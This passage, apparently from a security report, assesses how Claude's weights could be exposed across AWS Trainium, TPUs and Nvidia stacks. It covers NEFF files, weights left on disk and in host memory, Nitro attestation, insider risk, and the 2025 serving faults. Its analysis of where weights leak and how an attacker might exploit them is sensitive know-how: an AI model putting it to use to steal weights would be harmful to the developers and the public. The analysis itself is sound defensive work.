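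Selling TPUs also creates a risk for Gemini. While TPUs stayed in Google's buildings, outside attackers could rent them but not open them. Attackers who get hold of a delivered system can spend months probing its connectors and reverse-engineering its firmware. Any flaw they find may also affect the TPUs that serve Gemini, even if Gemini never runs on a machine Google has sold.

For now, few companies have these systems. Google still keeps most of its TPUs for itself (Ghoshal, 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*). Executives from Nebius, Lambda and CoreWeave, three clouds that rent out Nvidia GPUs, have turned TPUs down, according to Gardizy in *Nebius, Lambda and CoreWeave Say ‘No’ to TPUs Amid Google’s Push*. This limits how many companies hold the hardware, but it also means that a developer unhappy with Google as an operator has few others to choose from.

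## AWS Trainium: the Neuron toolchain inside Amazon's cloud

Trainium is the only one of the four chip families available from only one operator. Amazon rents the chips by the hour through AWS and does not sell them, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Ticker Take* (2026). A developer that adopts Trainium therefore has to accept Amazon as an operator.

### From a PyTorch model to a NEFF

Neuron, AWS's software for Trainium, includes a compiler, a runtime that loads programs onto the chips, and the Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI), a language for hand-written kernels. Each chip has eight NeuronCores, each with four engines. According to Neuron Science, the tensor engine multiplies tables of numbers, the vector and scalar engines handle simpler operations, and the GPSIMD engine runs general-purpose code for everything else. An NKI kernel assigns work to these engines.

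AWS's *Compilation* describes how vLLM prepares a model for Trainium. PyTorch records the model's operations as a graph, and AWS's plugin translates the graph into HLO, a format from Google's XLA. The Neuron compiler then produces a NEFF (Neuron Executable File Format) file, which the runtime loads. The compiler makes a separate NEFF for every combination of input length and batch size. Each NEFF also targets one family of AWS servers, according to AWS's *How to generate a NEFF file*. Compiling a large model from scratch takes 30 to 60 minutes, according to Hugging Face's *AWS Trainium & Inferentia documentation*, so developers cache the NEFFs.

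A NEFF is easy to open. According to AWS's *Work with NEFF Files*, it consists of a short header and an ordinary archive, which an AWS tool can unpack. The archive lists the program's buffers and data movements, which could help a thief work out the sizes of the model's layers. Constants, which can include weights, are in separate data files. The header contains a hash of the contents, but an attacker who alters the file can recalculate it, so developers should sign their own NEFFs.

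### When the NEFF contains weights

Whether the NEFF contains the model's weights depends on which Neuron function the developer uses. The older `trace` function puts them there by default, according to AWS's *PyTorch NeuronX Tracing API for Inference*. An option keeps them out of the NEFF, which also lets the developer replace them later without recompiling. The weights must still be elsewhere in the saved model, because AWS's example reloads that model and runs it without any other weight file.

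For large models, AWS's *ModelBuilderV2 API Reference* describes a safer default, in which the saved model contains no weights unless the developer asks for them. The developer compiles the program and loads the weights from separate files.

| Function and setting | Weights in the NEFF | Weights in the saved model |
|---|---|---|
| `trace`, default | Yes | Yes |
| `trace`, separate weights | No | Yes |
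| ModelBuilderV2, default | No | No |
| ModelBuilderV2, weights saved on request | No | Yes |

vLLM also reads the weights from ordinary files at startup. A developer can check its own build process by compiling the model twice with different random weights and unpacking both NEFFs. If the constants differ, weights are getting into the files.

Build servers do not need Trainium chips. AWS's *CPU Compilation* describes compiling on ordinary servers and sharing the NEFFs with production machines through a network folder. Two settings make a production machine stop with an error if a NEFF is missing, instead of compiling it. This limits production to programs from the build servers, if only they can write to the folder.

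### Copies left on disk and in host memory

Splitting the weights in advance creates another full copy on disk. AWS's *NxD Inference Weights Sharding Guide* gives timings for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, on a Trainium2 server. Splitting the weights and saving the pieces took 31 minutes, after which the model loaded in 108 seconds. Splitting them during loading took 187 seconds in total and saved nothing to disk. The extra copy, about 810 GB at 16 bits per weight, shortens each later start by about 80 seconds.

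AWS made splitting during loading the default, but warns that this can slow some models when they handle 32 or more requests at once, and recommends the saved copy in those cases. An engineer trying to speed up a service could therefore put a full set of weights on every server's disk without treating it as a security decision.

vLLM's newer loader leaves weights in host memory instead. AWS's *Checkpoint Loading Framework Capability* describes how it reads the files into the page cache, which is spare memory that the operating system uses for recently read files. Each process then takes its piece and sends it to the chip. Loading the same Llama model took 85 seconds the first time and 61 seconds the second, when the caches were already full. The speed-up depends on readable weights staying in host memory after loading. A developer that wants them gone has to clear the cache and accept slower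 restarts.

### Why a sharding plan for Nvidia does not carry over

A Trainium2 server connects its 16 chips in a 4 × 4 grid. Each chip has direct links only to its neighbours, and the links wrap around at the edges, a layout called a torus. An UltraServer joins four servers into a 4 × 4 × 4 torus of 64 chips. A message to the farthest chip needs six hops, two along each dimension. In Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, by contrast, switches connect every GPU to every other.

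The difference matters most for mixture-of-experts models, because any chip may need to send data to any other. On a torus, those messages pass through other chips and compete for the same links. *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025) reports that the links become a bottleneck as larger batches increase the message size from 16 KB to 1 MB.

AWS therefore added switches to most Trainium3 systems, which join 64 or 144 chips across two racks. The first switches have too few ports to reach every chip directly, so messages can take up to three hops in the 64-chip system and four in the 144-chip one. In the smaller system, each chip has 64 active lanes to the switches in its own rack but only 16 to the other rack. Patel and colleagues suggest spreading the experts within each rack and splitting individual tables of weights between the two racks. AWS plans to install larger switches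 during Trainium3's lifetime, so the best way to divide a model may change even on the same chips.

AWS's Llama example also splits the model into more pieces. It uses 64, one for each pair of the 16 chips' 128 cores, while a server with eight Nvidia B200s would normally use eight. The model's attention layers store information about each conversation in eight key-value heads, so each of the eight GPUs can hold one head. With 64 pieces, the loaders in AWS's *How to onboard a model to vLLM Neuron* copy each head onto eight core pairs. Each conversation then takes up eight times as much memory in total, unless the engineers choose a different split.

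Trainium3 does 4-bit arithmetic no faster than 8-bit. Patel and colleagues explain that Amazon and Anthropic can still load weights from HBM twice as fast by storing them in a custom 4-bit format and converting them to 8 bits on the chip. The custom format would give the developer another version of the weights to protect.

### What one line of code covers

AWS advertises that developers can switch from a GPU to Trainium by changing one line of code to `.to('neuron')`. This relies on TorchNeuron, an open-source add-on that makes Trainium a standard PyTorch device. TorchNeuron was still in public beta in Neuron 2.33.

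One line of code is enough to run many existing models on Trainium. When Neuron has no version of an operation, the host's CPU runs it instead, with a warning, according to AWS's *What is TorchNeuron?*. This keeps the model working but slows it down, and it brings any weights the operation needs back into host memory. AWS recommends compiling the model for production. After that, an operation that Neuron cannot translate normally causes an error. Developers write NKI kernels for still more speed.

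To serve a new model design through vLLM, engineers have to write the model's code for Neuron, match each stored weight to its place in that code, specify how to split the model, and manage the memory for conversations. AWS supplies ready-made parts for much of this, but warns that choosing the wrong method of encoding word positions produces garbage output without any error message, so engineers have to check the model's answers as well as the code.

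According to Patel and colleagues, Anthropic serves its models on Trainium with its own inference engine and only custom NKI kernels. Tom Brown of Anthropic told Semafor that designing for more than one chip is "a huge cost" but brings benefits later. He said a key benefit was Amazon's decision to open Trainium's instruction set, because Anthropic's engineers had needed to reverse-engineer Nvidia's. Brown's later port to AMD, done over a weekend with Claude, suggests that getting a first version running now takes much less work.

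AWS's claim is therefore fair for trying out a PyTorch model but misleading for a developer that wants to serve a frontier model cheaply.

### How far Nitro protects the chips

Nitro is the hardware and software underlying AWS's servers. Separate cards handle networking and storage, a security chip checks the firmware, and a small hypervisor divides the server into virtual machines. Amazon designed Nitro without any way for its staff to log in to a host and read customers' memory. Staff manage the hosts through a limited set of logged commands.

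NCC Group examined Nitro's design in 2023 and found no gap that would undermine Amazon's claims. A design review cannot rule out mistakes in the finished code or hardware.

Nitro's access rules cover the accelerators indirectly. The chips belong to the customer's virtual machine, so an administrator who cannot enter that machine has no ordinary way to read the chips' memory. Patel and colleagues describe how Nitro also encrypts traffic on the network between servers, which is separate from the links between chips in the same server.

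Amazon's Graviton CPUs, the hosts in the 144-chip Trainium3 system, encrypt the host's memory. AWS's product page for Trainium cites Nitro for security but does not list encryption for the accelerator's own memory (HBM). In 2024 AWS announced plans to let customers send encrypted data from verified software into Trainium2, but the product page does not list that feature either. Until AWS documents a stronger barrier, a developer should assume that only Nitro's access rules protect weights in HBM.

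Like confidential computing, Nitro does not protect against malicious code in the customer's own virtual machine. Neuron includes a function that copies certain buffers from the chip to the host.

### What a customer can attest

AWS offers attestation for two kinds of virtual machine. A Nitro Enclave is a small isolated machine that has no disk or network connection of its own and cannot use accelerators. Since 2025, AWS has offered attestation for full-size virtual machines, including those with accelerators, through a virtual security chip called NitroTPM. Nitro signs the attestation report, and AWS's Key Management Service (KMS) can check it before releasing the key that decrypts the weights.

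A developer can therefore check that its approved software is running before it sends weights to a Trainium server. But Amazon signs the report used for this check, and the report describes the virtual machine. An Nvidia GPU in confidential mode also signs its own report.

| What the developer wants to know | Trainium server with NitroTPM | Nvidia GPU in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Which software is running on the host | Report signed by Amazon's Nitro | Report signed by the CPU |
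| Whether the accelerator and its firmware are genuine | Has to trust Amazon | Report signed by the GPU |
| Whether the operator can read the weights | Has to trust Nitro's design | CPU and GPU block a malicious host |

The two arrangements may be about equally hard for an outside attacker or an ordinary Amazon administrator to defeat. They differ most against an attacker who can change Nitro itself, perhaps by taking over the team that signs its updates. An altered Nitro could read the weights and still sign a report showing no tampering. Hardware from a second company would make this harder, as in Apple's arrangement with Google.

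### How many copies Amazon may be hosting

AWS quotes James Bradbury of Anthropic as saying that almost a million Trainium2 chips were training and serving Claude. By June 2026, the number had passed one million, according to BNN Bloomberg. daily.dev's *An exclusive tour of Amazon’s Trainium lab*, a summary of a TechCrunch article, put the number of Trainium chips in use at 1.4 million across three generations. By these figures, Claude would run on roughly 70% of them.

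These figures combine training and serving. If half of a million chips served a 1 TB model, with one copy per 16-chip server, there would be about 31,000 copies of the weights. All of them would run on the same stack, so a serious flaw in Neuron or Nitro could expose every copy. OpenAI's Trainium commitment would put a second leading developer's weights behind the same protections.

### Designer, operator, investor and reseller

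Amazon designs and operates Trainium, so it controls the accelerator, the security system around it and the building. The most dangerous insiders are the few people who can approve firmware for Nitro or Trainium, because their changes could reach the whole fleet. Repair staff can handle the machines but have less power, since Nitro encrypts the local disks and destroys the keys when a customer gives up a server.

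Engineers at Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip unit, also work closely with Anthropic. In an early trial of a first-generation Trainium chip, an Anthropic employee found a performance flaw in the compiler within a weekend, according to Semafor. As with AMD's kernels, this work can reveal a model's design to the chipmaker's engineers even if they never see its weights.

Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by 2025, according to TIME's *Inside Amazon’s Race to Build the AI Industry’s Biggest Datacenters*. The investment gives Amazon no technical access, but it means that a theft of Claude's weights would hurt Amazon too. Amazon's management therefore has a reason to spend money on security, though this incentive does little to stop a bribed or coerced employee.

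Reselling Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for offering models from many developers, widens access more directly. According to AWS's documentation, each developer's software is copied into accounts that Amazon's Bedrock team runs and the developer cannot enter. This keeps customers' prompts away from Anthropic, but it also prevents Anthropic from administering those accounts or checking their logs. Anthropic can decide which software receives the key when it rents Trainium chips directly, but on Bedrock it also depends on Amazon for that decision.

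Anthropic has committed to AWS for ten years, and it cannot take its Trainium software to another cloud. But it uses most Trainium chips, so it is better placed than any other customer to press Amazon for chips that sign their own attestation reports.

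## Anthropic: one model on four chip families, and the faults of 2025

Anthropic runs its model Claude on all four chip families, so its contract with Amazon is one of many. Two sources give an idea of what this involves: the company's filings for a share sale in autumn 2026, and its account of three faults that degraded some of Claude's answers in August and September 2025.

### What Anthropic has agreed to buy

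The filings began in October 2026 with a prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the prospectus lists $542 billion to $567 billion in commitments for future computing capacity. About $417 billion of this is for deals that start in 2026 or 2027 and run for one to twenty years. The rest is for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, a little under half its revenue.

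An amended prospectus a week later gave a wider total of about $895 billion, covering commitments of every kind, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Roughly $214 billion of that is uncertain, because one side can still cancel or the supplier must first find money, a building or a permit. Anthropic expected to pay $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026. The share sale would bring the company less than that, $56 billion to $63 billion before fees, at the price range in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

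Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that Anthropic has committed to pay its three main clouds at least $276.2 billion, even if it doesn't use the capacity. Google is due $121.3 billion of this, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver. These guarantees limit its bargaining power, because it can threaten to place future orders elsewhere but can't threaten to abandon existing ones.

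They also make it expensive to take weights off a stack in an emergency. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon is for more than $100 billion over ten years, an average of about $190 million a week. If engineers found a serious flaw in Trainium's software and removed Claude from every Trainium chip for a week, Anthropic would waste about $190 million of capacity, plus any lost sales.

Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went on answering customers' requests, and most of the rest went on research and development. Cheaper inference would therefore have reduced only the serving share of the bill, which was at most about $3 billion.

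### How four families become nine stacks

Nine combinations of chip family and operator appear in Anthropic's announcements and in reporting on them. Some already run Claude, and others are only under contract.

| Chips | Operator | In use | Still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Trainium | Amazon | Over one million Trainium2 chips by April 2026 | Up to 5 GW in total, through Trainium4 |
| Google TPU | Google | Yes, with over 1 GW due during 2026 | About 5 GW, starting in 2027 |
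| Google TPU | Fluidstack | None confirmed | Over 1 GW |
| Nvidia GPU | SpaceX | Over 220,000 GPUs at the first site | Full delivery due in December 2026 |
| Nvidia GPU | Microsoft | Amount not announced | Up to 1 GW |
| Nvidia GPU | CoreWeave | Due to start during 2026 | Amount not announced |
| Nvidia GPU | Lambda | None confirmed | Vera Rubin systems |
| Nvidia GPU | Nscale | None confirmed | Vera Rubin systems |
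| AMD Instinct | Not named | MI355X | Up to 2 GW of MI455X from the first half of 2027 |

The Google figures come from Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* and a later announcement with Broadcom. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* covers the first SpaceX site. Anthropic (2025) announced the Microsoft contract. CoreWeave appears in Converge Digest's *What We Know About Anthropic’s Infrastructure Commitments So Far*, and 22V Research (2026) names the chips for Lambda and Nscale.

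Four of these pairs are certainly in use, and the Microsoft and CoreWeave ones probably are too. In the units used earlier, securing six stacks at five named operators takes 4*f* + 5*o* + 6*s*, plus another *o* if a sixth operator hosts the AMD GPUs. Adding Fluidstack, Lambda and Nscale brings this to 4*f* + 8*o* + 9*s*. Anthropic's security work is now increasing because it is adding operators, mostly for Nvidia GPUs, rather than new chip families.

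The true number of stacks may be higher. Claude was already running on Nvidia GPUs in September 2025, before Anthropic announced any of the Nvidia contracts in the table, so Anthropic may use another operator for those GPUs. Other deals don't specify the chips. *Anthropic's scramble for compute is reshaping how AI labs finance their chips* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a $10 billion agreement with Volta Infra, then seven months old, and compares Anthropic's buying to a hedging strategy. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) lists a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a site in Kentucky, due in 2027 and 2028.

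One stack can also contain machines with different protections. SpaceX's first site, Colossus 1, has H100, H200 and GB200 GPUs, according to Converge Digest. The Microsoft contract covers Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems, of which only Vera Rubin clearly supports confidential computing across a whole rack. Anthropic's key policy would need separate rules for each.

22V Research estimates that Nvidia's share of Anthropic's chips will peak in 2027 and that the share of custom chips from Broadcom, which helps make TPUs, will exceed 70% by the end of the decade. Even with that shift, Anthropic would have fewer stacks only if it removed Claude's weights from the other chips altogether.

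### SpaceX and the price of capacity at short notice

SpaceX is the most unusual operator on the list because it rents GPUs to Anthropic while its own AI business trains competing models. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1 and expected to have the GPUs within the month, which left little time to secure a new stack.

Later agreements raised the possible total to $120.5 billion through 2029. TMTPost's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026) puts the cost at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. If either did, Anthropic would have to erase its weights from a very large number of servers before SpaceX, a rival, took the servers back.

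Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, including $5.0 billion under short-term commitments. This short-term capacity costs significantly more than comparable capacity under long contracts, according to the amended prospectus. As a result, computing costs rose to 58% of revenue, from 48% a quarter earlier.

Cape Fear Advisors points out that SpaceX's largest customer paid it almost exactly $5.0 billion in the same quarter, and that Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic. If the two sums are the same money, about half of Anthropic's computing bill went on Nvidia GPUs at premium prices when its software could run on all four chip families.

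This counts against the idea that using several chip families lowers prices. Liang (2026) argues in *Anthropic's multi-platform AI strategy pressures Nvidia pricing power* that Anthropic's approach weakens Nvidia's hold on prices. That may be true for orders placed years ahead. But when Anthropic needed chips within weeks, it apparently paid whatever the available ones cost.

### The software that assigns the work

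Anthropic uses what the prospectus calls a "proprietary orchestration layer" to assign jobs to Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and AMD GPUs across different clouds. According to the prospectus, this software took "years of significant investment to build", keeps costs down and makes the company less dependent on any one supplier.

Such software doesn't need to hold any weights, but if it can order a new copy of the model to start, it can cause a server to fetch the weights and request their key. An attacker who controlled the software might be able to start a copy on the worst-protected stack. The key broker at each stack should therefore run its own checks rather than accept an order from the orchestration layer as proof that a server is safe.

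The orchestration layer also connects stacks that would otherwise be fairly independent. A flaw in Trainium's compiler does not affect Nvidia servers, but a stolen administrator account for the orchestration layer could affect both Trainium and Nvidia servers.

### Anthropic Direct

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all supply Anthropic, invest in it, buy its products and compete with it. The prospectus warns that they could put their own computing needs first and may learn things about Anthropic's business that help them compete. These risks are one reason for Anthropic Direct, a plan for data centers dedicated to the company.

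Partners will find the land, power and buildings and manage the sites, and Anthropic will lease the capacity. The leases signed so far total $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. Cape Fear Advisors explains that Anthropic secures the buildings early and postpones its choice of accelerator until it knows better what it needs. The option to wait is worth more to a developer that can use several chip families, but the security team may learn late which attestation system a building has to support.

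The Fluidstack sites follow a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes five data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity and over 1 gigawatt of leased TPU systems to put in them. Investors lent roughly $35 billion to buy the TPUs, and Broadcom has conditionally agreed to support much of that debt if Anthropic stops paying.

Dedicated sites, like purchased TPUs, keep competitors' administrators away from the machines that hold Claude, but Anthropic has to arrange the security services that a cloud normally provides. The partners' staff will also be inside the buildings every day. The leases should specify who erases the disks before a lender or landlord takes a machine back.

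### Three faults at once

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. At the time Claude ran on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. Customers reached it through Anthropic's own API (an interface for sending requests from software), through Amazon's Bedrock or through Google's similar service, Vertex AI. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three faults that overlapped:

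| Fault | Began | Models | Effect | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Requests went to the wrong servers | Fix began 4 September, finished 18 September |
| TPU misconfiguration | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Out-of-place characters, errors in code | 28 August for Opus, 2 September for Sonnet |
| Top-k fault in the XLA compiler | 25–26 August | Haiku 3.5, probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The likeliest next token sometimes vanished | 4 September for Haiku, 12 September for Opus |

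The routing error sent some ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a new feature, which would allow requests of up to one million tokens. Kellogg (2025) guesses in *Anthropic full postmortem* that these servers held a differently trained version of the model.

At first the error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic balanced traffic increased the error rate, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests were misrouted. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. Even a low error rate can affect that many people, because if each message independently has a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, the chance of at least one error reaches 30% after about 44 messages.

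The errors were clustered, though, because the routing was "sticky". Once a conversation had reached the wrong server, its next messages usually went there too, so some users got one poor answer after another while others noticed nothing.

No chip caused this fault, and a developer using a single chip family could have made the same mistake. It affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

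The TPU misconfiguration did depend on the hardware. An error in a performance optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

### How the likeliest token disappeared

The compiler fault was the hardest to find. It affected the last step in producing a token, after the model has assigned a probability to every token in its vocabulary.

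Claude then draws a token at random according to those probabilities. To avoid an occasional absurd choice, it uses top-p sampling, which ranks the tokens from most to least likely, keeps them until their combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.99, and discards the rest. Suppose "Paris" has probability 0.90, "the" has 0.06 and "a" has 0.035. These add up to 0.995, so Claude draws from these three.

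Ranking the whole vocabulary is slow on TPUs, because Anthropic splits the model over tens of chips and the chips would have to sort the list together. A top-k operation is faster because it finds only the *k* largest numbers. Anthropic used an approximate version, which is faster still. A common method of approximation divides the list into bins, takes the largest number from each bin and ranks only those. If two of the *k* largest numbers share a bin, the smaller one is lost. The largest number in the list should always be kept, because it is also the largest in its bin.

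The compiled top-k operation returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model settings, and dropped the most likely token. In the example, it would drop "Paris", and Claude would continue with "the" or "a".

This fault had existed for some time, but a fix for a different problem had hidden it. Claude computed the probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The TPU's vector units work in 32 bits, and by default XLA may run some steps in 32 bits because that is faster. Two steps in the same calculation could therefore rank different tokens as the most likely.

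As a simplified example of how this can remove a token, suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.4025, which bf16 rounds to about 0.4023. If one step computes the highest probability in 32 bits, and the next keeps only tokens whose 16-bit value is at least that high, the second step removes the most likely token because 0.4023 is less than 0.4025.

In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that tokens sometimes went missing when the temperature, a setting for randomness, was zero. Its engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025, they rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. The removal exposed users to the worse fault in the approximate top-k operation.

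The fault was also inconsistent, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Results depended on which operations ran before or after, and even on whether debugging tools were on. XLA compiles a whole step of the model as one program, so adding a debugging operation can change the program and make the fault disappear.

Trainium and Nvidia GPUs do not use XLA's TPU compiler, so the fault could not occur on them. Neither TPU fault affected Bedrock or Vertex AI. If Vertex AI was serving the same models on TPUs, who was affected depended on each service's software version and settings as well as the chip family.

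Anthropic replaced the approximate top-k operation with an exact one, which had become fast enough to use, and moved more of the calculation to 32 bits, accepting a small loss of efficiency. It also reversed the change on Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the fault there.

### Why the diagnosis took weeks

Between 26 August and 2 September, a bad answer from Sonnet 4 could have come from any of the three faults. An engineer who reversed one change and still saw complaints might reasonably have concluded that the change was harmless. Each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and the reports did not point to a single cause.

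Anthropic's tests also missed the problem. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a damaged system can still get a normal score.

Small faults are hard to detect by testing. Suppose a healthy system answers 80% of test questions correctly and a faulty one 79%. With 1,000 questions, chance moves each score by about 1.3 percentage points, which is more than the difference between them. A tester would need around 13,000 questions on each system to detect the difference with reasonable confidence. Using the same questions on both systems reduces that number, but the routing error at first affected only 0.8% of requests, so it would have lowered such a score by well under one point even if every misrouted answer had been wrong.

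Privacy rules slowed the work further, because Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations. Those limits also help protect against insiders, and a developer that loosens them during an outage makes it easier to steal conversations, a separate risk from the theft of model weights.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that any infrastructure change requires checks on every platform and configuration. A developer serving five models on six stacks with ten settings each would have to check 300 combinations, compared with 50 on one stack.

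The evidence that using several chip families caused the faults is weak, because a developer that used only TPUs could have suffered all three. The evidence that it slowed the diagnosis is stronger, since the differences between platforms were part of what confused the engineers.

### Testing that the chips agree

Anthropic says it holds all its platforms to "strict equivalence standards", so that users get equally good answers whichever chip serves them. It cannot require identical numbers, because chips that add in different orders can get different results even when neither is faulty. In bf16, for example, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, but adding the two 1s first gives 258.

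Equivalence testing must separate these harmless differences from real errors. Engineers can start by comparing each kernel's result with a slow, high-precision calculation, allowing a small tolerance. This catches most coding mistakes but misses faults that appear only when the compiler combines several operations.

The next level is the whole model. Two chips may choose different words early in an answer and then write different texts, so comparing finished answers is not very informative. A better test gives both chips the same text up to a certain point and compares their probabilities for the next token. A standard measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

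D = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here *p* is a token's probability on the reference system, *q* is its probability on the tested system, and the sum runs over all tokens. If the reference system gives two tokens probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 and the tested system gives them 0.89 and 0.11, D is about 0.0005. D is about 0.37 if the tested system gives both tokens 0.50, and infinite if it gives the most likely token a probability of zero.

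That comparison would have caught the top-k fault only if the engineers made it after the sampling step, since the model's original probabilities were correct. They would also have needed to test the batch sizes that triggered the fault. A simpler check is to run the sampler on many random inputs of different sizes and confirm that the most likely token is always among the candidates.

The programmer Mike Hearn, quoted by InfoQ, made a similar criticism. He noted an apparent lack of unit tests (small automatic checks of individual pieces of code) and complained that Anthropic's main remedy was to run more evaluations of the whole model. His point is fair for the top-k fault but applies less to the routing error, which a test of the sampling code could not have found.

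Anthropic promised to make its evaluations more sensitive and to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. This may have helped in April 2026, when users again complained about quality. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the company could immediately confirm that its inference systems were unaffected. The company traced the complaints to three product changes, but the investigation took about a month.

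Using several chip families also helps with testing. A developer with only TPUs has to compare its TPU results with a slow reference calculation or an earlier version of the same software. A developer that also has Nvidia GPUs can compare two fast systems whose different compilers are unlikely to make the same mistake. Anthropic had this option in 2025 but still took more than a week to begin fixing the top-k fault.

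### What the faults mean for the weights

The three faults made answers worse but did not expose any weights. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that an attacker caused them or could have used them to copy the model. They are evidence of how hard it is to check several stacks, which affects security only indirectly.

Anthropic corrected the routing logic on 4 September, but according to FAUN.dev's *Anthropic unveils three infrastructure bugs behind Claude's performance issues*, the fix was not complete on Vertex AI until 16 September and on Bedrock until 18 September. If a security patch spread at that pace, the slowest platform would remain vulnerable for two weeks after the first was patched. Anthropic would presumably move faster for a flaw that threatened the weights. The routing error barely affected Bedrock and Vertex AI, so Anthropic had little reason to hurry there.

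Anthropic took eight days to reverse a fault whose symptoms users could see, such as Thai characters in an English sentence. If a tampered program leaked the weights through small changes in word choice, the signs would be much harder to notice.

### Whether the flexibility is worth it

InfoQ reported that Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind questioned whether the flexibility was worth slower development and a worse customer experience. Schmid is not neutral, since Google competes with Anthropic and serves its own models mainly on one chip family. But his question is reasonable, because Anthropic's engineers spent weeks on faults that harmed paying customers, and the company has since added AMD as a fourth chip family.

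Anthropic (2026) says that using several kinds of chip lets it match each job to the chip that suits it best, and gives customers better performance and greater resilience. Tom Brown made the same point about matching work to hardware when AMD announced its deal. Converge Digest suggests that Anthropic uses Trainium mainly for large-scale training, TPUs for high-volume serving and some training, and Nvidia GPUs for sudden increases in demand. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026) adds that large AI developers buy from several suppliers to avoid bottlenecks.

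The faults of 2025 give some support to the claim about resilience, because customers on Bedrock and Vertex AI escaped both TPU faults. But Anthropic ended those faults by reversing its changes, and its account doesn't mention moving traffic from TPUs to other chips. Moving traffic this way requires spare capacity on the other chips, which Anthropic often lacked. When it announced the larger Amazon agreement in April 2026, Anthropic admitted that rapid growth had hurt reliability and performance at busy times.

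The extra supply is easier to demonstrate. When Anthropic announced the SpaceX deal, it doubled Claude Code's five-hour usage limits and stopped lowering them at peak hours, crediting this deal and its other recent ones. A developer whose software ran only on Trainium and TPUs could not have used the SpaceX GPUs. In 2026, running on several chip families let Anthropic serve customers it would otherwise have had to turn away or ration.

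Anthropic also stresses that Claude is the only frontier model on sale from all three of the largest clouds. This is a reason to have several operators but not several chip families, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent out Nvidia GPUs. An Nvidia-only Claude could be on all three clouds with a security risk of *f* + 3*o* + 3*s*. But Anthropic would then have to find enough Nvidia GPUs to replace more than a million Trainium chips and over a gigawatt of TPUs, when it was already paying extra for the GPUs it had.

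## Published flaws in serving systems and how many stacks each reached

Some flaws published by security researchers could have let a thief copy a model, unlike the faults that affected Claude in 2025. The published flaws help show whether a new stack adds new weaknesses or mostly repeats those a developer already has.

Most published flaws get a number in a public catalogue called CVE and a severity score from 0 to 10. For a developer with several stacks, the number of stacks a flaw reaches matters as much as its score. A flaw in Nvidia's container software affects only servers with Nvidia GPUs. A flaw in vLLM can affect servers with any chip that vLLM supports, and a flaw in Linux can affect the host of any accelerator.

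### Flaws that come with one chip family

Developers usually run serving software in containers, which package a program with the files it needs but share the host's operating system. The Nvidia Container Toolkit connects containers to the GPUs. In May 2025 the cloud security company Wiz reported a flaw in the toolkit at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, a malicious container could take full control of the host, including the models and data of every other customer on the same hardware. Nvidia announced the fix, version 1.17.8, on 15 July, 59 days after the report. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), listed no known exploitation as of 18 July.

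The flaw scored 9.0 for severity, but it was most dangerous in services where unrelated customers run their own containers on shared servers. A developer that rents whole servers and runs only its own containers would have been at risk mainly if an attacker had put a malicious container into its software supply chain. Keeping the servers off the internet would not have prevented that. Wiz recommends separating customers with a stronger barrier than containers alone, such as virtual machines.

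Two days before the toolkit report, Wiz told Nvidia about a chain of flaws in its Triton Inference Server. An attacker could exploit them over the network without an account and might gain complete control of the server. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* lists model theft among the consequences. Nvidia fixed the flaws in version 25.07 on 4 August, 81 days after Wiz reported them. Developers that used vLLM or their own software instead of Triton were not exposed to these flaws.

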